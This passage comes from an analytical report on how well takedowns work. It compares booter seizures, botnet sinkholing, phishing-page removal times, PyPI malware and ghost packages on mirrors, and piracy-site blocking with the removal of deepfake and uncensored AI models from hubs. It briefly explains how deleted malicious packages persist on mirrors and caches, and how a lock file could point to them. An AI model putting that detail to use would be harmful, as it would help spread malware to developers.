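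After police seized AlphaBay in 2017, many of its users moved to a rival market called Hansa. Police took advantage of this move, as Dutch police were secretly monitoring Hansa. The episode doesn't show how much of AlphaBay's trade eventually recovered elsewhere.

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. Police can seize the servers that send it instructions or redirect the infected computers to a harmless server (sinkholing). *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software to follow three malware operations that police targeted in autumn 2015. The records cover one day a week for a year from October 2015.

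The three reacted differently:

- Dridex, which stole banking details, expanded throughout a 60-day sinkholing operation and shrank only months later. The records start just eight days before that operation, so there is hardly any baseline.
- Dorkbot's use of servers dropped sharply after a combined seizure and sinkholing, but only briefly. Its activity had always fluctuated, which makes the drop hard to attribute to the police.
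- Upatre, a program that installed other malware, declined for about six weeks after arrests in Moscow aimed at one of its main partners. The following April, its operators switched from email services to newly generated Russian web addresses, and its use of web addresses rose again.

None of these comparisons has a control group. A broader study of spam, which Ife and colleagues cite, found that most botnet takedowns had little effect after six weeks and that those involving physical seizure worked best over the long term.

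Botnets, unlike booters, resemble downloaded models in that the software stays on people's computers after a takedown. Millions of machines still carried the Conficker worm years after defenders sinkholed it. But an infected computer that no longer receives instructions from the control servers is of limited use to the criminal, while a downloaded model works as before.

### The attempt to remove Kiwi Farms

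In 2022, after a public campaign, internet companies, not police, tried to force the harassment forum Kiwi Farms offline. *No Easy Way Out* compares activity before and after 3 September, when Cloudflare stopped protecting the site from denial-of-service attacks. It uses the forum's full public archive of 10.1 million posts, Telegram messages, web traffic estimates and posts from the forum's main rival.

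The attention helped the forum at first. Visits doubled the day after Cloudflare's announcement, and worldwide search interest rose sevenfold. As companies cut off the forum's web addresses, visitors moved to others, often within a day or two. The forum was completely offline for only two periods of about a week each, in September and October. It ended up with a hosting company that the forum's owner had founded.

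Posts, active users and visits nevertheless fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. Those who had moved to Telegram quickly returned once the forum was back online. The data end two months after the second outage, which is too early to tell whether the loss was permanent. The campaigners had moved on long before then. Their hashtag drew nearly 900 tweets a day at its peak, but fewer than 100 within a few weeks.

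Deleting a well-known model could also cause a burst of interest, drive away most casual users and leave a committed group that keeps going. But people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies.

### What made a return costly

The most visible loss for a returning booter was its customers. Many operators had erased their records for safety, so they had to ask everyone to register again, and they offered extra days of service as compensation. One booter in the 2018 operation kept its accounts, and Kopp and colleagues found that their old login worked at its new address. Within three days of the seizure, that address ranked among the million most popular sites on the web. A free model has no customer accounts to lose, and a re-uploaded file works as well as before. But the re-upload starts without the original's download count, user comments and incoming links, which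 makes it harder to find and to judge.

Lost trust is harder to measure. Before the first wave, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them about the law. They drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded within a week or so of the peak. Light Blue Touchpaper argues that their main value was making people wonder whether the next booter they joined was run by the police.

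Models have a partial equivalent. A stranger's re-upload might carry malware, as the trojan repositories on Hugging Face did, or be a different model. But anyone who knows the original's exact hash can check whether the file is identical, which a booter's customers cannot do. Police could also list fake copies, but they would have to leave out the real weights to avoid distributing the model themselves.

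Arrests can stop an operator from starting again the next day, but Collier and colleagues leave open whether seizures can work without them. The December 2022 results don't answer this, because they don't separate the booters whose operators police arrested from the others. *No Easy Way Out* concludes that court orders against one Kiwi Farms service provider after another are unlikely to work unless the authorities also arrest or deter the people who maintain the site. A widely downloaded model has no such maintainer, so arresting the uploader would help mainly by deterring others from reposting it. Whether posting it is a crime depends on the model and the country.

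Making booters harder to find may have worked best. In October 2016, Hack Forums closed the section where booters advertised and customers compared them. Attacks then stayed 30% below the expected level for 13 weeks, the longest drop after any event in Collier and colleagues' study. A replacement forum opened a few months later but attracted fewer than 800 members. A major directory of booters also shut down after the first wave in 2022.

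The National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 requests between April and August 2024 to remove booters from its search results. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports that booters have since almost disappeared from search engines, but its attack records end a year before the requests, so they can't show whether attacks fell as a result. Many customers may already have known of other booters, since about a quarter of the internet addresses in the researchers' logs visited more than one seized booter.

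This obstacle applies to models more closely than the others do. A hub can leave a model out of its search, and a search engine can remove the model's page from its results. The files stay online, as they do when an index site closes, but newcomers have trouble finding them.

Payment companies had a large effect on the booters' income. When PayPal began closing booters' accounts, only 11% of customers who had paid by PayPal at vDOS, then one of the best-known services, switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. Kiwi Farms lost access to Visa, Mastercard and PayPal in 2016 with no visible effect on activity, presumably because members didn't pay to post. People who download a free model don't pay either. Payment companies can pressure the hub that hosts it, as they later did with Civitai, but someone who gives away a copy has no revenue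 for them to cut off.

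## How long harmful material stays up before removal

Police seizures are rare. More often, someone complains to the company that hosts a harmful page or file, and the company deletes it. The delay before removal matters especially for models, because removal can't undo earlier downloads. Researchers have measured this delay most thoroughly for phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another company to trick visitors into entering their passwords. Some disappear within minutes and others last for months. Much of the difference depends on whether anyone with a reason to act knows about the page.

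### Starting and stopping the clock

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, tracked phishing sites for eight weeks. They took the addresses from PhishTank, a public list to which people report suspicious pages, and checked each site twice an hour until it disappeared. They measured from when PhishTank received the report, which makes the delay look shorter because it omits any time the site had already been up. They also excluded sites that were dead before the first check, because they couldn't tell a removed page from a mistyped address. This makes the delay look longer because it leaves out the quickest removals.

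The remaining 1,695 ordinary phishing sites lasted 62 hours on average, but half were gone within 20 hours. The mean is much higher than the median because a few sites stayed up far longer, the longest for more than 17 weeks.

The lifetimes closely fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. The fitted curve has a mean of 3.011 and a standard deviation of 1.467, which gives a median lifetime of e^3.011, or about 20 hours, and a mean lifetime of e^(3.011 + 1.467²/2), or about 60 hours. Moore and Clayton suggest that the lifetimes follow this distribution because removal depends on several independent conditions, such as whether somebody detects the site and whether the host has dealt with phishing before.

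On the fitted curve, only about 7% of sites last longer than a week, but they account for half of all the hours that phishing sites spend online. About half of the sites online on any particular day would therefore be ones that last more than a week. The median lifetime describes a typical site, but the number of sites online at any moment depends on the mean, so the λD model uses the mean.

Average removal times are too low if they leave out sites that are still up when a study ends. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, examined 2,585 websites that people had reported in 2007 for hosting child sexual abuse images. By April 2008, 2,531 of them had removed the images at least once, after an average of 562 hours. The other 54 had stayed up for an average of about 11 months. Including these 54 sites, 2% of the total, raises the mean to 719 hours. The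 true mean is even higher, because all 54 still had the images when the study ended.

Survival analysis accounts for items still online when a study ends by counting each item only for the period in which researchers could watch it. Suppose a study follows 100 deepfake adapters and the hub deletes 20 in their first week. Of the 80 left, 40 went online only a week before the study ended, so nobody knows whether they lasted a second week. The hub deletes 10 of the other 40 in their second week. The estimated chance of lasting two weeks is 80/100 × 30/40, or 60%. Counting the 40 unknown cases as survivors would give 70%, and using only the 30 deleted adapters would suggest that none lasts two weeks.

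It can also be unclear when to stop timing a case. The NetBeacon Institute (2026), which collects reports of abusive domain names, runs two monitoring systems. One checks each case for 30 days, while the other stops after seven days, or sooner if it detects action against the domain. An error page may mean that the host suspended the account, or only that it blocks visitors from the checking computer's country.

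Material can also come back at the same address. Images reappeared within 24 weeks on 41% of the child abuse websites in the 2008 study. For phishing, Moore and Clayton found that criminals broke back into about 22% of the hijacked machines over a similar period. The reasons they give include free hosts not checking whether a supposedly different customer was uploading identical content, and administrators leaving the original security hole open. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the child abuse figure includes some free hosting. But a study that tracks material only until its first removal would miss both kinds of return.

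### Who wants the material gone

The 2008 study compared several kinds of illegal or fraudulent website. The table shows how long each lasted and who was trying to remove it.

| Material | Who pursued it | Sites | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median lifetime (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free hosts, known to the imitated company | The company | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing on free hosts, unknown to the company | Not the company | 155 | 115 | 29 |
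| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 696 | 222 | 24.5 |
| Sites recruiting money launderers | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308 | 188 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Pharmacies on fast-flux networks | Apparently nobody | 82 | 1,371 | 1,405 |

A median of zero means that most sites were gone before the researchers could visit them. The first two rows cover sites that imitated the same company's two brands in January 2008. Sites missing from the company's own list lasted about 27 times as long on average as those it knew about. On hijacked machines, the mean was 3.5 hours for sites it knew about and 104 hours for those it didn't. Another study by Moore and Clayton, reported by CircleID (2008), found that phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the firm hired to remove them didn't know they existed.

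A harmful site can stay up even when people know about it, if nobody feels responsible for removing it. Phishing gangs use websites that offer jobs to recruit people to launder the stolen money. Some of these sites invent a company, and others impersonate a real one, which usually just posts a warning on its own website. The recruitment sites hurt banks in general, but no bank could be sure that removing one would help it rather than a competitor, so the banks left removal to volunteers. Similarly, when one gang put fake pages for many banks on the same servers, Moore and Clayton heard privately that banks tended not to worry until spam emails mentioned their own brand.

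The online pharmacies are the best evidence that motive affects how long a site stays up more than technology does. They used fast-flux hosting, in which a web address keeps switching between hijacked computers, so the only practical way to remove a site is to have its domain name suspended. Phishing sites that also used fast-flux hosting lasted 96 hours on average, while the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long.

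Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, but they stayed up over 150 times longer than the phishing sites that the company was pursuing. Moore and Clayton attribute this to the route that complaints took. Banks wrote directly to hosts in any country. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline that supplied the records, did so only for British hosts, from which it expected removal within 48 hours. For a site abroad, it told that country's police and perhaps a local hotline, then took no further action. Each organisation could add a delay, and police might want to gather evidence first. The foundation said that contacting foreign hosts itself would be "treading on other people's toes".

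The size of that gap depends on the comparison. If phishing sites that the company didn't know about are included, phishing sites on free hosts lasted 48 hours on average, and child abuse images lasted 15 times as long. The foundation also checked its sites only once a day, too rarely to record a removal within a few hours. The researchers didn't know whether the child abuse sites used evasive hosting, although even fast-flux phishing sites came down much sooner than the child abuse sites. The figures reflect procedures from 2007, so they don't describe how hotlines work today.

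Hosts tend to comply with someone who persists, even if the complaint is wrong. In a 2004 experiment described by Moore and Clayton, Dutch campaigners posted a text long out of copyright with ten internet providers, then claimed that it infringed copyright. Seven providers removed it, taking between three hours and three days, and some acted only after a second message. A hub that deleted every model as soon as someone complained would also remove some lawful ones.

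### Phishing lifetimes since 2020

*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study, followed 286,237 phishing addresses over five months. It measured each address's lifetime from when the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, listed it, and checked the address every 30 minutes. The mean lifetime was 54 hours and the median was 5.5 hours. Pages imitating the US Postal Service had a median of 1.8 hours, compared with 8.7 for those imitating Facebook.

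The newer study's median is about a quarter of the 2007 figure, but its mean is almost the same. This could mean that hosts now deal with ordinary cases faster and still miss the difficult ones. However, the studies used different lists, and only the older one excluded sites that were already offline when first checked, so some of the change may come from the method. Lee and colleagues also report separate means for pages that Google's blocklist caught and those it missed, and together these imply an overall mean of about 40 hours, which doesn't quite match the one they report.

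The crawler in one phishing study treated a page as gone after three failed checks in a row, but 3.2% of pages later came back. A failed check also doesn't show who took the page down. Criminals abandon some pages themselves, so how long a phishing page stays up isn't always how long it took someone else to remove it.

Warnings in the main web browsers could keep people away from material that a host won't delete. Google's blocklist, which triggers these warnings, listed only 18% of the addresses, and 84% of those pages were already down when it listed them.

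Other recent studies timed domain names and obtained very different results:

- *INFERMAL* (2025) reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars, the companies that sell domain names. These domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average, and similar ones that the researchers didn't report stayed up for 61. Many registrars may already have known about them from shared lists or other people's complaints.
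- *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains lost their registration an average of 11.5 days after detection. Names that resembled a genuine one lasted 23 days.
- *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examined 5,854 domains from scam text messages that phone users had reported. Their median lifetime was 118 days.

A host can delete a phishing page while its domain name stays registered, so lifetimes measured by domain registration will be longer than those measured by whether the page still loads. The type of scam may also affect the lifetime.

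A phishing page can stop drawing victims before it is removed. *Sunrise to Sunset* recorded 4.8 million visits by victims over a year and found that the average phishing campaign took 21 hours from its start to its last victim. A page that nobody advertises any more does little damage even if it stays up for weeks. People can find a model on a hub through search for as long as it is there, so it doesn't depend on a burst of spam.

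Quick removal doesn't seem to discourage criminals much. *INFERMAL* found almost no relationship between how fast a registrar's malicious domains went down and how many criminals registered there. Registrars that verified a buyer's email address or phone number before the sale had 70% fewer malicious domains, after adjusting for other differences. Both findings are correlations, but the first suggests that deleting models faster might not reduce re-uploads.

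### Malicious packages on PyPI

The Python Package Index (PyPI) resembles a model hub more closely than a web host does. It distributes free packages of Python code, and almost anyone can upload one. Criminals use it to spread malware, often by giving a package a name similar to that of a popular one.

PyPI (2025) said it had processed more than 2,000 malware reports that year. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took four days. These times measure how quickly staff respond to a report, so they exclude the time before anyone notices the malware, as well as any malware that nobody reports.

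An earlier analysis, PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), measured the time between the first and last emails in each conversation about a malware report and found that most took less than about eight hours. It excluded seven conversations that took more than 14 days. Including them with the roughly 1,300 conversations in the data would have raised the mean by at least 1.8 hours but barely changed the median.

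PyPI had one full-time security employee at the end of 2024, and volunteers did much of the remaining work. To act faster, it had begun quarantining suspicious projects, which stops people from installing them but lets an administrator reverse the decision. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators had quarantined about 140 projects since August and cleared only one. It also proposes quarantining a project automatically after reports from two trusted researchers, or from one trusted researcher and one other user.

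Two attacks in 2026 show how long it can take for harmful packages to be reported and then quarantined. Criminals used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of two established packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report about LiteLLM arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and quarantine followed 1 hour 12 minutes later. For Telnyx, the first report took 1 hour 45 minutes and quarantine took another 1 hour 57 minutes. The Telnyx quarantine was automatic, but it took longer than the human response to LiteLLM.

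LiteLLM's infected versions were up for about two and a half hours, but people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times, or nearly 800 times a minute. The package is extremely popular, and many systems fetch the newest version automatically. A new deepfake adapter would get downloads more slowly, but the number of copies made before removal still depends on the download rate as well as the delay, so a hub would need to act fastest on its most popular models.

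PyPI's speed fits the incentive explanation, since malware endangers the people who use PyPI. Outside security researchers regularly scan new packages, know whom to contact, and send reports through a priority channel.

### What is known about models

Journalists and security researchers have documented individual cases of harmful models staying up, which give minimum times to removal. In July 2025, the news site Transformer found a model on Hugging Face made to generate sexual images of a teenage-looking actress. The model had been up for almost five months and was still there when the article appeared. Transformer also found dozens of models for making pornographic images of other female celebrities.

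Hugging Face had already had some warning, because 404 Media had reported about a week earlier that it hosted thousands of models of real people. Those models were still up. Shortly before publication, Transformer sent the company the address of every model it had reviewed. By 24 July the company had removed some of them, but others remained, including a video model whose description referred to a film released when the actress was 15. The company hadn't banned the most prolific uploaders, and a brief further search found many more such models in their accounts.

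The company acted faster in the November 2026 trojan case, disabling the infected repositories about a day after a researcher's public report. As with PyPI, the malware threatened the hub's own users. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the hub's procedures may have changed in the 16 months between them.

Press reports cannot establish how long harmful models typically stay up. A reporter who searches a hub on one day is more likely to find a model that has been up for months than one that moderators delete within an hour, and models that are removed quickly leave little trace. Editors also have more reason to publish egregious cases. When a reporter sends a list of links to the company that runs the hub, any removal that follows shows how the company responds to the press, and it may respond differently to ordinary users.

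To measure removal times properly, researchers could record every new repository that matches certain terms, check each one daily for several months, note when somebody first reported it, and use survival analysis to account for those still up at the end. They would need the hub's records to distinguish takedowns from deletions by uploaders and to find reports that users sent privately.

Researchers would also need to estimate how many harmful models their search terms had missed. Moore and Clayton did this for one set of money-laundering sites by comparing two sources. Spam emails advertised 44 sites, public lists contained 18, and 14 appeared in both. The emails therefore included 14 of the 18 listed sites, or 78%. If they included the same share of all the sites, the total would be about 57. The method assumes that the sources are independent and that the population stays the same during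 the study. A journalist's list of deepfake models and a hub's user reports might both favour models of famous people, which would make the estimate too low.

### Who pursues a harmful model

A bank loses money and its customers' trust while a phishing page is up. The bank can watch for new pages, hire a specialist firm to remove them and keep contacting the host until it responds. Few harmful models have an opponent with both that motive and those resources.

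The person depicted by a deepfake model may have a stronger personal reason to act than any bank, but she may not know the model exists. A copy under a meaningless name is hard to find, and she may have to search for it on every hub. A celebrity can pay someone to do this, but a private individual usually can't. Removing the model of her also doesn't help the hundreds of other people whose models are in the same uploader's account. Nobody has a reason to pursue the whole collection because each person is harmed by only one file in it. Banks left the money-laundering sites alone for much the same reason.

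It isn't obvious who would press a hub to remove an uncensored language model. The model depicts nobody, and its future victims can't know that they will be harmed. The original developer might object, but many open-weight licences allow modification. That leaves researchers, journalists and regulators, who, like the volunteers in the 2008 study, care about the problem but can pursue only some of the cases. If the incentive explanation holds for hubs, they should remove malware fastest, deepfake models more slowly and uncensored language models slowest.

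Reporting a harmful model to the right company should be easier than reporting child abuse images was in 2007, because a complaint about a Hugging Face repository can go straight to Hugging Face without passing through a foreign hotline or police force. A hub that offers free storage also has less to lose from deleting an account than a web host does from cutting off a paying customer. Moore and Clayton give this as a likely reason why phishing pages on free hosts were removed sooner than average.

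Inexperience can explain some slow responses. One free host in the 2007 study, Italy's alice.it, removed none of its phishing pages for about a month after they first appeared, then began removing them promptly. A new model hub might be similarly slow at first. But inexperience doesn't explain why Hugging Face left some of the deepfake models up in July 2025, because the company already had their exact addresses.

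## Files that are easy to copy: malicious packages and pirated films

PyPI, the registry of free Python packages, handles most malware reports within a day, but copies made before then often remain on other servers. Programs make most of those copies automatically, whereas people copy pirated films on purpose. Unlike the booter seizures, both cases show what happens to a file after its host deletes it.

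Software registries also resemble model hubs in how they distribute files. One main host holds most of the files, and a program can download them by name. A developer enters the name of a package, and someone running a model can enter the name of its Hugging Face repository.

### How mirrors keep what the registry deletes

Universities and companies run mirrors of software registries to speed up downloads or to get around internet censorship. Some mirrors copy the whole registry on a schedule. Others are caches, which save a file the first time a user asks for it.

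A mirror's settings determine whether it keeps a file that the registry has deleted. *package manager mirroring* (2026), an overview of the available tools, describes two ways to sync a mirror with a program called Pulp. Additive syncing fetches new files and keeps all the old ones, while exact syncing also removes whatever the registry has removed. Bandersnatch, the standard program for mirroring PyPI, only adds files in normal use. To remove files that PyPI has deleted, the operator has to run a separate command that checks the mirror against PyPI.

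One operator complained about this in *Enhance bandersnatch mirror to optionally delete packages detected as no longer found*, a request to bandersnatch's developers. The operator's mirror copied a malicious package on 6 March. By the next day, bandersnatch had detected that the package was gone from PyPI, but it kept the local copy. Staff came across it on 18 March and deleted it by hand.

Syncing more often doesn't solve the problem. Tsinghua University's mirror starts a new sync five minutes after the last one succeeds, according to the TUNA help page *PyPI 软件仓库*. New malware can therefore arrive within minutes and stay after PyPI deletes it. Mirrors also copy from one another. The University of Science and Technology of China takes its package listings from Tsinghua and sends users there for any file it hasn't stored itself.

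### How many malicious packages remain

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, collected 4,669 samples of malicious code, including 2,035 PyPI packages. Their summary says that packages persist on mirrors and that over 72% remained for an extended period after discovery. The 72% figure is not the share still on mirrors.

For 861 packages, the team compared the time from release to discovery with the time from discovery to the last recorded download. The second period was longer for 622 packages (72%). Two packages had downloads about 1,500 days after discovery, but the 622 would also include a package discovered one day after release and last downloaded two days later. The download records come from PyPI's own servers, so they can't show that a mirror still had the file.

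The team also looked for the 2,035 packages on 14 mirrors. These are seven of the results:

| Mirror | Malicious packages found | Share of 2,035 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 1,661 | 82% |
| Beijing Foreign Studies University | 1,638 | 80% |
| Tencent | 1,362 | 67% |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | 450 | 22% |
| Kakao (South Korea) | 224 | 11% |
| Huawei | 88 | 4% |
| Aliyun | 5 | 0.2% |

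This check shows that the copies existed, but not how long they had been there. The high shares also partly reflect how the team built its sample. When PyPI had already deleted a package, the team tried to get the file from four Chinese mirrors, including Tsinghua's and Tencent's, so a package that no mirror had kept was less likely to be in the sample.

Starting from a list of names avoids this bias. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) listed 23,730 malicious packages from ten software ecosystems and searched 23 mirrors for those that registries had removed. It obtained 9,141 packages (39%) from mirrors and all other sources combined. The mirrors covered only three of the ecosystems, but most of the packages came from two of those, PyPI and npm (the main JavaScript registry).

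*Investigating Package Related Security Threats in Software Registries* (Gu, Ying and colleagues) compared six registries with 17 mirrors over a year from January 2021. It calls packages that a registry has removed but a mirror still supplies "ghost packages". It counted 110,096 deletions from PyPI, and for 85,192 of them nobody had reused the package's name. The mirror run by Douban, a Chinese internet company, still had 51,387 deleted packages, and Tsinghua's had 32,616. If all of these belong to the 85,192, the two mirrors had kept about 60% and 38% of that group. Nearly all were harmless packages that their developers had withdrawn, but a mirror that ignores deletions also keeps harmful ones.

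Attackers can still use a ghost package. In December 2021 somebody published a package called pydspace, which contained no malicious code but required another package that did. PyPI had removed that second package more than nine months earlier, so anyone installing pydspace from PyPI got an error, but people who used the Douban or Tsinghua mirrors got the malware.

### What mirror operators did when told

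*IntelliRadar* (2024) gathered public reports of malicious packages and checked whether five Chinese mirrors of PyPI still had them. In spring 2024 it found 781 on Tsinghua's mirror, 168 on Tencent's, 53 on Douban's, nine on Beijing Foreign Studies University's and one on Aliyun's. A further scan in January 2025 brought the total to 2,035. Only five of those were on Aliyun's mirror, so a large mirror can keep its copy clean. The paper points out that mirrors get no formal notice when PyPI removes a malicious package, so the others may not have known what to delete.

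*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that a program that examines the code itself found more than 4,500 malicious packages on the major PyPI mirrors. The mirrors are largely the same and the scan seems to date from around spring 2024, so the two totals shouldn't be added. Both totals may also count some files twice. Douban's mirror now redirects to Tencent's, and Beijing Foreign Studies University's redirects to Tsinghua's, so the same stored file can appear at two addresses.

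Tencent and Tsinghua both removed the packages that the researchers reported. Tencent also resynchronised its mirror and asked for a way to get an up-to-date list so that it could delete such packages automatically. Tsinghua's maintainers replied that most of the packages no longer existed on PyPI but that the syncing process had left them on their mirror. They said they were using other software to clear them in bulk.

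Gu and colleagues had already reported ghost packages to Tsinghua and Aliyun, which both blamed outdated mirroring software. Aliyun fixed the fault, but Tsinghua still had hundreds of malicious packages in 2024. A one-off clean-up removes only the listed packages. Packages later deleted at the source will still build up on a mirror unless it also copies deletions.

The Go programming language has a similar gap. Most Go packages are hosted on GitHub, a site where developers publish code. Google runs a cache that keeps each version so that software depending on it will still build if the original disappears. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) traced a campaign that published infected copies of real Go packages. By June 2025, 74 of the infected packages were gone from GitHub, but Google's cache still supplied all of them in July.

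They also give a figure of 99.4% for a larger group of 1,586 packages, but this is weaker evidence of survival because they checked the cache in July and GitHub in August. Some packages may still have been on GitHub when the cache supplied them, and the cache may have dropped some by the time they were gone from GitHub.

After the researchers reported the campaign, GitHub removed 684 repositories and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 of the 2,289 malicious versions. Of the 2,113 malicious repositories the researchers found by hand on GitHub, 1,723 had no match among the cached packages, possibly because nobody had requested them through the cache. A harmful model that a hub deletes before anyone downloads it may likewise leave no copy behind.

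### Files that remain after their page is gone

PyPI itself keeps files that appear to have been deleted. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, describes a test on a practice version of PyPI. The author uploaded a package, saved its direct download address and deleted the package. Installing it by name then failed, but installing it from the saved address worked, because deletion had removed the package from the listing but left the file in storage.

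Developers may not notice that they depend on such a file. The installation tool uv records exactly what a project needs in a "lock file", including the files' direct addresses. It later fetches the files from those addresses without checking PyPI's listing. An attacker could upload a malicious package, delete it before security scanners detect it, and include its address in a project's lock file.

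Few people seem to use these leftover files. Most of the removed packages that the author checked had only a few recorded downloads, mainly by web browsers and mirroring tools. An exception was a harmless version of a package called umap, which was downloaded more than 1,000 times after 1 January 2026, about two months after its removal. Most of those downloads were through uv, and they kept people's projects working.

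PyPI has long kept the files of deleted packages. In *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions*, a Python forum discussion, a PyPI representative explained that the registry never removes a package file from storage unless the law requires it, which is very rare. A model hub could also leave files available for download after removing a model's page, without its users knowing. To check that a takedown has worked, someone would have to request the model's files at their direct addresses as well as look for its page.

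The forum discussion began when a company called StableBuild announced its archive of PyPI. It had been taking daily snapshots since September 2023 and offered every deleted package for download without registration. It wanted to protect developers whose software stops working when an author withdraws a package. The PyPI representative warned that the collection probably contained a lot of malware. StableBuild then added warnings to packages that appear on a public list of malicious ones, but kept the files available. Researchers keep such copies too. *DONAPI* (2024), a project to detect malicious npm packages, maintained a copy of npm that marks deleted packages as deleted but keeps their files.

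An operator who has a harmful file by accident will usually delete it on request, and exact syncing would remove it automatically. Neither works on an archive that exists to preserve deleted files. Better syncing could even help archivists, who could use a registry's deletion notices to decide what to save. The people who saved models when Civitai banned them were archivists of this kind. Google's Go cache is harder to classify, because it keeps files on purpose but removes malicious ones when researchers report them.

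### Closing one pirate site

Pirated films have many willing distributors, so closing one site shows whether users will move to others. Kino.to was Germany's most popular site for streaming pirated films until the authorities shut it down in June 2011. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2015) compares the behaviour of a panel of German internet users before and after the shutdown, using their browsing records.

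Over the next four weeks, people who had used kino.to cut their use of pirate sites by about 30%, but the fall was short-lived. Their use of licensed film sites rose by only 2.5%. Existing pirate sites grew and new ones appeared, so an audience that had mostly used one site was now spread across several. The researchers argue that this made any further crackdown more expensive, because the authorities would have to close several sites to reach the same number of people.

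The closure of Megaupload, a file-storage site that US authorities seized in January 2012, seems to have helped legal sales more. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries. Revenue rose most where Megaupload had been most popular, as we would expect if the closure led people to pay for films. They estimate that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5–8.5%.

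*Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) found a less favourable result in cinemas. It compared films that had been available on Megaupload with films that hadn't. Only films that opened in many cinemas gained from the site's closure, and the average effect was negative. The paper suggests this is because people who watch pirated copies spread the word about smaller films. Both studies measure sales, so they don't show how much piracy moved to other sites.

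### Blocking one site or many at once

Blocking leaves a site online but makes it harder to reach. British courts have ordered internet providers to block piracy sites in several rounds. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2015) compared these rounds in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*. They grouped people by how much they had used the sites before the block, with non-users as the control group.

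In May 2012 internet providers blocked a single site, The Pirate Bay. Its users turned to other pirate sites, mirrors of The Pirate Bay or virtual private networks, which hide traffic from the provider. Their use of legal services barely changed. *Baywatch* (Poort, Leenheer and colleagues, 2014), a Dutch study of Pirate Bay blocking, similarly found no lasting effect on the share of people downloading from illegal sources.

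In October and November 2013, British providers blocked 19 major sites. People who had used them increased their use of paid streaming services by 12% on average. The increase was 3.5% for the lightest users of the blocked sites and 23.6% for the heaviest. This pattern makes it more likely that the blocks caused the change.

Danaher, Smith and Telang examined a third round of blocking in *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), after providers blocked 53 sites in November 2014. Visits to those sites fell by 90%, and visits to unblocked pirate sites did not increase. Among people who had used the blocked sites, total piracy fell by 22%. Their visits to paid streaming services rose by 6%, and they watched 10% more videos on legal ad-funded services.

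Even 53 blocks left most of these users' piracy in place, although the blocked visits didn't all move to other pirate sites. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 90%, and total pirate visits fell by 22%. If no visits moved elsewhere, the blocked sites had received about 24% of these users' pirate visits (0.22 ÷ 0.90), and the other 76% had gone to sites that the courts hadn't blocked.

Blocking many sites probably works better because it removes the best-known alternatives at once, which fits the theory that people switch only if a substitute is easy to find and worth the trouble. But the number of sites was not the only difference between the rounds. Netflix had launched in Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost access to pirate sites in 2013 or 2014 had better legal options than The Pirate Bay's users did. The film industry's US trade association has also helped fund the university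 research group behind the British studies and *Gone in 60 Seconds*.

### How closely models fit these cases

File size limits who can copy a whole repository. All of PyPI takes up 41.8 terabytes, according to *From bandersnatch*, the documentation for velodex, a rival mirroring program. The GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, which hold models for ordinary computers, take up about 61 times as much. A university can mirror a whole software registry, but few could afford to mirror a model hub. Caches that save what people request are more realistic, and they would mostly keep popular models.

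Individual adapters are far larger than the malicious Go packages, 96% of which are no more than 500 kilobytes, but smaller than a typical film. Millions of people already store and share films, so size won't stop them from storing and sharing adapters.

Files differ more in how many people want to keep them than in size. Hardly anyone except attackers and researchers wants a malicious package, so most copies disappear once a few mirror operators act. A deepfake model of a celebrity, like a film, may have thousands of people willing to keep copies, while one of a private individual may have only a few. A notice from one hub to the others could greatly reduce the availability of a model that few people want, but it would have much less effect on a popular one.

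The effect of removal also depends on whether users need one exact file. Software often needs a specific package, which is why removing it from the listing stops most installations even though the file remains in storage. A film viewer wants a particular title but will accept any copy. Someone looking for a deepfake model of a particular person will accept any model that depicts her well, and if none is left, someone with enough photographs can train another. People who want an uncensored language model have an even wider choice, since several different models may do the same job.

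Films have legal substitutes. The British blocks led some people to use them, but kino.to's users in Germany hardly moved to them. Nobody can lawfully offer sexual deepfakes of a person who hasn't consented, so people who lose access to a deepfake model must find another illegal source or give up. Ordinary chatbots can replace an uncensored model for many tasks, but not for the requests they refuse. It isn't clear whether the lack of a legal substitute makes people search harder.

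A takedown by a single hub resembles the Pirate Bay block more than the later rounds, because the other hubs and index sites stay open. Coordinated removal might work better, but it would reduce use by less than the British figures suggest, because people need a working site only once to download a model, unlike people who stream pirated films and need one for every film.

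## The Civitai ban of 2025: which removed models could still be found

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Other hubs stayed open, and volunteers had already begun saving the files. Within about two months, a journalist found copies of more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, so roughly a tenth or more were still publicly available. A later study of eight sites reports higher percentages, but they measure something different. Neither source shows how much people used the copies.

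### Deepfake models before the ban

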